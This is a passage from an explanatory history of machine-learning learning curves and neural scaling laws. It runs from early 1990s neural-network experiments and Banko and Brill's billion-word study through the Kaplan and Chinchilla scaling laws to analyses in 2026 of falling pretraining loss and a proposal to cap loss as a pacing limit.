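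- **From about 500 to 3,000 examples**, the loss fell faster than 1/n. An additional term proportional to 1/n² fitted this range well. The coefficient of this term grows roughly as N² and depends on the details of the model, so it is not universal.

A forecast based on fewer than 400 examples would have been too pessimistic because it would have missed the steeper part of the curve. Müller and colleagues expected most practical applications to show both the bend and the faster fall. They warned that methods for choosing a model's size often assume a smoother curve. Larger networks needed more examples to reach the large-n range, about 5,000 for one with 212 parameters.

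These results cast some doubt on the AT&T estimate, because that network had fewer than six training examples per weight. With 84 inputs, 30 hidden units and 2 outputs, it had about 2,600 weights. But the number of examples needed per weight evidently varies, since the Bell Labs forecasts for linear classifiers worked with at most ten.

### Exponential curves

Other experiments cast doubt on whether the curves were power laws. Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, found that the error of some networks fell exponentially with n. The two kinds of curve can give very different forecasts. For example, an error of 10% at 200 examples would fall to 0.04% at 1,000 examples if it halved with every 100 more, but only to 2% if it fell as 1/n.

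The conference version of this work, *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, describes two pairs of tasks. In the simplest task, the network received 50 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to report whether more than half were 1. Its counterpart used real numbers between 0 and 1 and asked whether their sum was above 25. The other pair had 26 inputs and required hidden units, because the correct answer depended on whether the last input disagreed with the majority, or the threshold result, of the first 25. The networks could represent all four rules exactly, so the lowest achievable error was zero.

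Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 or 40 networks at each training set size n. To test for an exponential, they checked whether the logarithm of the error was linear in n. To test for a 1/n law, they checked whether 1/error was linear in n. The 1/n law was the better fit for the tasks with real-valued inputs. For the simpler one, the squared correlation r², which is 1 for a perfect straight line, was 0.996 for the 1/n law and 0.943 for the exponential. The exponential was the better fit for the tasks with binary inputs. For the harder one, r² was 0.994 for the exponential and 0.940 for the 1/n law, but a further test of fit was inconclusive, and part of the curve seemed to fall more slowly than an exponential. Cohn and Tesauro did not try power laws with exponents other than 1.

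The real-valued curves were within a small constant factor of a worst-case bound, so such bounds can be close to typical performance. The binary curves were harder to explain. Physicists had predicted exponential learning if there is a gap in error between the perfect network and the best imperfect one, but Cohn and Tesauro found no evidence of a gap. In the 50-input majority task, a small change in the weights can make a network wrong on just one of the 2^50 possible inputs, an error of about 10^−15. They suggested that training might somehow avoid such nearly perfect networks.

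Gu and Takahashi (2000), in *Exponential or Polynomial Learning Curves?*, offered an explanation that reduces learning to hypothesis testing, the statistical problem of deciding between competing explanations of the data. In simple cases, the probability of choosing the wrong one of two fixed hypotheses falls exponentially with the number of observations. Their theory applies to networks and training sets of finite size, and they used it to interpret some of Cohn and Tesauro's exponential curves. Schuurmans had responded to the same experiments in *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves*. As Viering and Loog explain, he analyzed the curve's shape for a fixed distribution instead of the worst case.

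Later comparisons on real data gave conflicting results about which formula fits best. In their review, Viering and Loog report that a power law with a floor often fits well. B. Gu and colleagues, for example, found that it extrapolated the curves of decision trees and logistic regression best overall. But when Brumen and colleagues fitted decision-tree curves on 121 datasets, an exponential with a floor fit best on 64 and a power law with a floor on 13. They measured how well each formula matched the points used to fit it, which is an easier test than predicting the error at larger training set sizes. Viering and Loog concluded that no single formula describes all learning curves.

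### Curves that rise with more data

More data does not always lower the expected error, even for a sensible learning method, although every formula in this dispute assumes that it does. Suppose a program estimates the probability that a coin lands heads, and initially considers all probabilities equally likely. Before any flips, it predicts heads with probability 1/2. If the coin is fair, this is exactly right, and the expected log loss is 0.693. After one flip, the program predicts the side it has just seen with probability 2/3, and the expected loss rises to 0.752. The loss approaches 0.693 again only as the number of flips becomes very large.

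Viering and Loog describe two other patterns that matter for classifiers, peaking and dipping. In peaking, the error rises to a maximum and then falls. Researchers had shown this by 1989 for a linear classifier that minimizes squared error. Its error often peaks when n is close to the number of inputs. The Bell Labs linear classifier also minimized squared error, so measurements near 256 examples could have been a poor basis for a forecast. In dipping, the error falls, then rises and never returns to its minimum. This can happen when the model cannot represent the true rule and training minimizes something other than the error rate.

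*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measures how common ill-behaved learning curves are, using curves for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets, mostly with 25 training runs at each training-set size. A curve counts as ill-behaved if its error rises significantly at some point or it violates diminishing returns, for example by dropping suddenly. On a carefully selected group of 72 datasets, about 14% of curves were ill-behaved. Peaking occurred in 4.4% and dipping in 7.1%. The statistical test could produce at most 5% false positives, so noise alone does not explain the result.

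The rate was 1.5% for decision trees but 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network with hidden units that researchers were studying in the early 1990s. Some of the perceptrons' curves had sudden drops like those in the physicists' calculations, and Yan and colleagues knew of no earlier examples on real datasets. However, rescaling every input to the same mean and variance removed most of the perceptrons' irregularities, and the way training divided the data into batches caused some of their peaks. The study used default settings and covered only tabular datasets, which are usually much smaller than those used to train large neural networks.

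Ill-behaved curves were much harder to fit. The typical squared error of a fitted power law was more than ten times larger for curves that rose somewhere than for curves that did not. Yan and colleagues also tested successive halving, an automated version of the shortcut that Cortes and colleagues had warned against. It trains all the candidates on a small dataset, drops the worst, and repeats with more data. It almost always chose the best or second-best of five methods whose curves rarely crossed, but it did less well with five whose curves crossed often. Extrapolation does not reliably solve this problem. Yan and colleagues cite studies in which it often worked no better than picking the method with the lowest error so far.

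## From a billion words in 2001 to the neural scaling laws

In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research found crossing learning curves in their language research too. They wanted to improve a grammar checker and had limited time. Before designing new algorithms or better features, they tried training existing algorithms on much more text.

Earlier learning curves gave little reason to expect much from larger training sets. In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill plotted the accuracy of winnow, the best algorithm then known for their task, on training sets of up to a million words. The curve seemed to be leveling off, as earlier curves for sentence parsers had. But the plot had a linear horizontal axis, on which any curve with diminishing returns looks flat towards the right.

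### The billion-word experiments

The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". The program received a sentence with a marker in place of the word and had to pick the right one. Training examples needed no manual labeling, because well-edited text nearly always uses the correct word.

Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose, a thousand times as much as anyone had used for the task of choosing between confusable words. They tested on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and averaged the results over ten sets of such words. The training text included nothing from the *Journal*, so their curves show the error on text from a somewhat different source, whereas theoretical learning curves assume that the training and test data come from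 the same source.

Accuracy was still rising at a billion words of training text. The rise looked log-linear, meaning that accuracy increased by about the same amount each time the training text grew by the same factor. The worst algorithm trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million.

The ranking of the algorithms also changed. The simplest one, a memory-based learner, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. It counts how often each candidate word has appeared between the same two neighboring words. If it has never seen that pair of neighbors, it uses the previous word alone, then the next word alone, and finally whichever candidate is most common. It probably fell behind because it ignores everything except the two neighbors, while algorithms such as winnow also use words farther away.

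In their second paper of 2001, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill tested whether other ways of raising accuracy still worked with so much data. One was to let three algorithms vote. This helped with very small training sets, but it added little beyond a million words and lowered accuracy on the largest sets. Voting works when the algorithms make different mistakes, and their mistakes became more alike as the training set grew. When two algorithms were trained on a million words, one was right in 26% of the cases that the other got wrong, but with a billion words this fell to 16%.

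Banko and Brill also tried to avoid the need for more labels. They trained ten classifiers on random resamplings of a million labeled words, had them label more text, and added an example to the training set when all ten agreed on its label. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million more words of text to draw on, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million. Training on correct labels for the full billion words gave 98.8%. Banko and Brill suggested that the examples the classifiers agreed on were a biased sample, and that this bias eventually outweighed the benefit of having more examples. Human labels improved accuracy more when people labeled a mixture of random examples and examples on which the classifiers disagreed. For a fixed number of labels, accuracy was higher when the program could choose examples from a larger pool of text.

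To find out how much more data could achieve, Banko and Brill read through a sample of winnow's errors after a billion words of training:

- In 57% of them, the sentence contained an informative word that had never appeared in the training text. More text could fix these errors.
- In 42%, the features that winnow used were not enough to determine the answer. In "It's like you're king of the hill", for instance, the choice between "you're" and "your" depends on the structure of the whole sentence. More text would not help with these.
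- The remaining 1% were mistakes in the newspaper.

They concluded that the field should put more effort into enlarging its training sets and less into comparing algorithms on small ones. For most tasks, this would mean paying people to label text. They estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour. If software could find exactly the 5% of words that an automatic tagger had mislabeled, the cost would fall to $2 million. If each correction also fixed nine similar errors, it would fall to $200,000. Neither tool existed, but the estimates made a much larger collection seem at least conceivable.

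### Log-linear curves and power laws

Each tenfold increase in data removes a fixed number of percentage points from the error on a log-linear curve, whereas on a power law without a floor it removes a fixed share of the remaining error. The table compares a log-linear curve with two power laws that start from the same error at a million words.

| Words of training text | Log-linear, 5 points per tenfold increase | Power law that halves the error per tenfold increase (γ ≈ 0.3) | Power law with γ = 0.1 |
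|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 million | 15% | 10% | 15.9% |
| 100 million | 10% | 5% | 12.6% |
| 1 billion | 5% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| 10 billion | 0% | 1.25% | 8.0% |

The log-linear curve reaches zero error at 10 billion words and would give negative error beyond that, so it can only be an approximation over a limited range. But a power law with a small exponent is easy to mistake for it. With γ = 0.1, the first three tenfold increases in n remove 4.1, 3.3 and 2.6 points of error, so the power law bends only slightly on a plot of accuracy against the logarithm of n.

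Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, interpreted Banko and Brill's curves as power laws in the error, and did the same for the memory that the algorithms needed. Banko and Brill had written that the storage used by winnow and the memory-based learner also grew "log-linearly", but they had plotted it with logarithms on both axes, where a straight line is a power law. Hestness and colleagues estimated its exponent at about 0.72, so a thousand times as much text would require about 145 times as much storage.

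Banko and Brill did not fit exponents to their accuracy curves, but their table of results for two word pairs is enough to estimate them roughly. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 0.9624 at a million words to 0.9878 at a billion, so the error fell by a factor of 3.1. If the error floor is zero, γ = log(3.1)/log(1,000), or about 0.16. For "among" and "between", accuracy rose from 0.8183 to 0.9021, which gives γ ≈ 0.09. These estimates are not evidence that the curves are power laws, because two points always fit a power law exactly.

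The exponents also depend on the assumed error floor. If 43% of the error at a billion words would remain with any amount of text, as the analysis of winnow's mistakes suggests, the same accuracies give exponents of about 0.22 and 0.13. Either way, the exponents are well below the 1/2 to 1 that most theories of the early 1990s predicted.

Training sets soon outgrew a billion words. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) at Google counted word sequences in up to two trillion words of text, and translation quality was still improving at the largest sizes. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), also at Google, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data do better than elaborate models with less data.

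### Exponents for deep networks

Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, were the first to measure learning curves for modern neural networks across several fields. They split large datasets into training sets, each twice the size of the last, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For each size they searched for the network that did best on held-out data, so the number of parameters grew with the number of examples. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

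They found power laws in all four fields. The last column of the table assumes a floor of zero.

| Task and measure of error | Exponent γ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word, log loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character, log loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translating German to English, share of wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Transcribing speech, share of wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
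| Naming the object in a photograph, share of wrong answers | 0.309 | 9 times |
| The same, counting only cases where the top five guesses are all wrong | 0.488 | 4 times |

Hestness and colleagues compared these exponents with the results of Amari, Seung and others, and concluded that prior theory did not explain them. To match the theory's assumptions more closely, they kept the network size fixed in the translation experiments. The curves then fitted a power law with a floor, as theory predicts, but the exponents for two network sizes were 0.36 and 0.30 instead of 1/2. The exponent of 0.128 in the table describes the best network at each training set size and comes from a formula without a floor, which may account for some of the difference.

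The network's design made surprisingly little difference to the exponent. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent, as did two designs for speech. A better design lowered the amplitude, b, so its curve ran parallel to the other on a log-log plot. Hestness and colleagues therefore suggested testing new designs on small datasets, the shortcut that the Bell Labs group had warned against in 1993. Hestness and colleagues added that the datasets must not be too small, since their image classifiers did no better than random guessing with fewer than about 25 photographs per type of object.

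The size of the best network for predicting words also followed a power law. It grew roughly as n^0.7, where n is the amount of text, so ten times as much text required about five times as many parameters.

### Parameters, data and computation

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how each of three quantities limits a language model's loss. They worked at OpenAI with transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and measured text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When the other quantities were not a limit, the log loss fell as:

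- 1/N^0.076, where N is the number of parameters;
- 1/n^0.095, where n is the number of training tokens;
- 1/C^0.050, where C is the amount of computation, if N is chosen as well as possible.

Doubling the data therefore lowers the loss by about 6%, and doubling the computation lowers it by about 3%. The proportions of a network, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered much less than its total size. All three formulas let the loss fall toward zero, although Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that it must level off somewhere above zero.

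Their most influential result was that the best network size N grows as C^0.73, where C is the amount of computation used in training. Training takes about 6Nn arithmetic operations, so for a fixed C, a larger network has to learn from less text. With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore make the network more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted a floor and two power-law terms:

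loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/n^0.28

The first term is the floor on the loss, the second comes from the limited size of the network, and the third from the limited amount of text. Unlike Barron's bound of 1994, the formula has no term that rises with N, so a network can be too large only because computation is limited. If N·n is fixed, the loss is lowest when 0.34 times the second term equals 0.28 times the third. The best N then grows as about C^0.45 and the best n as about C^0.55. Two other analyses gave almost equal growth for both, and Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing N and n in equal proportion.

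They tested the advice against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. In the formula, Gopher's size adds 0.05 to the floor and its limited data adds 0.25, for a predicted loss of 1.99. Their new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and took about the same computation to train. Its size adds 0.08 and its data adds 0.16, for a predicted loss of 1.94. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly all the tests.

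One reason for the disagreement was the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Researchers normally lower it gradually until the end of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that the 2020 experiments had used the same schedule regardless of how much text a network received. Networks trained on less text therefore stopped while the learning rate was still high, which left their loss higher than it needed to be.

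Most of the gap between the exponents for data, 0.095 and 0.28, can come from whether the fitted formula includes a floor. In the 2022 formula, a very large network has a loss of 2.93 after a billion tokens and 2.34 after 10 billion. A power law without a floor, fitted to those two numbers, has an exponent of 0.098. The close match with 0.095 is partly luck, since the two groups used different text. But the same calculation gives 0.14 between 100 million and a billion tokens and 0.06 between 10 and 100 billion, so an exponent fitted without a floor depends on the range of the measurements.

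### Where the exponents come from

Most explanations of these exponents start from power laws in the data. Suppose a program has to memorize many separate facts, and the i-th most common fact appears with probability proportional to 1/i^(1+s). After n examples, the program has probably seen the facts with a probability above about 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/(1+s)). Its error is the total probability of the facts it has not seen, which is proportional to n^(−s/(1+s)). If s is 0.1, the exponent is 0.09. Marcus Hutter derived exponents of this kind in 2021. The rare facts resemble the unseen words that caused most of winnow's remaining errors.

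Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted the exponent from measurements of real text. Their argument concerns how far back a model can usefully look when it predicts the next token:

1. The correlation between two tokens gets weaker with the distance t between them, roughly as 1/t^q.
2. With n training tokens, random variation in the measured correlations is about 1/√n. A model can detect a correlation only if 1/t^q is larger than this, so it can use tokens up to a distance of about n^(1/(2q)).
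3. The next token is easier to predict with more context. With t previous tokens, the remaining uncertainty is above its floor by an amount proportional to 1/t^p.
4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives an excess loss proportional to 1/n^(p/(2q)).

The exponent γ is therefore p/(2q). When the correlations fade more slowly, q is smaller and learning is faster, because distant tokens become usable sooner. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated p at 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and at 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents agreed very well with the learning curves of two kinds of transformer trained on these texts.

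The argument assumes that a model learns to use the tokens within its reach faster than its reach grows. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that count word sequences, so the argument would not apply to Banko and Brill's algorithms. The prediction also depends partly on neural networks. Counting every long sequence of tokens is infeasible, so they estimated p from the losses of trained networks, although different designs gave consistent values. Both collections of text are also much smaller than the training sets of commercial models.

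*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes the opposite, that changing the data or the architecture alters the amplitudes of the power laws but not their exponents. It draws on recent work in which power laws arise without any power law in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues mention one such case, networks trained on random walks on graphs. One of the theories behind the hypothesis gives an exponent of 1/3 for the number of parameters when a network has the best ratio of depth to width, close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured.

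Hestness and colleagues found different exponents for words, speech and images. These differences may not come from the data, because the team fitted the curves without a floor and used different measures of error, and either choice can change the apparent exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues' results for two kinds of text are more direct evidence that the exponent depends on the data, though so far only for small models.

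### Losses of the largest models in 2026

Companies had mostly kept the losses of their largest models secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in a post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The models were tested on code that OpenAI had held out from training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The log loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

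A neural scaling law with fixed coefficients predicts that the decline will slow if training runs grow at a steady rate. If the exponent is 0.28, using ten times as much data each year would remove 48% of the remaining excess loss caused by limited data, so each year's improvement would be about half the previous one. For the decline to speed up, training runs must have grown faster or better methods must have changed the coefficients. A scaling law fitted to one training method does not predict when researchers will find a better one.

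The forum user gw (2026) gave a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power within a few months. On this account, the sudden drop is a delayed improvement and need not continue at the same rate.

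The measurements have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out dataset is small and that the figures may not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and uncorrected figures would understate the progress made before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thought possible but unlikely.

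Loss also measures only part of what a model can do. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress in between almost entirely to later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

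Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to the loss and stay above them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that he listed the unknown floor among the difficulties. Without knowing the floor, nobody can tell what share of the excess loss a further drop of 0.1 would remove.
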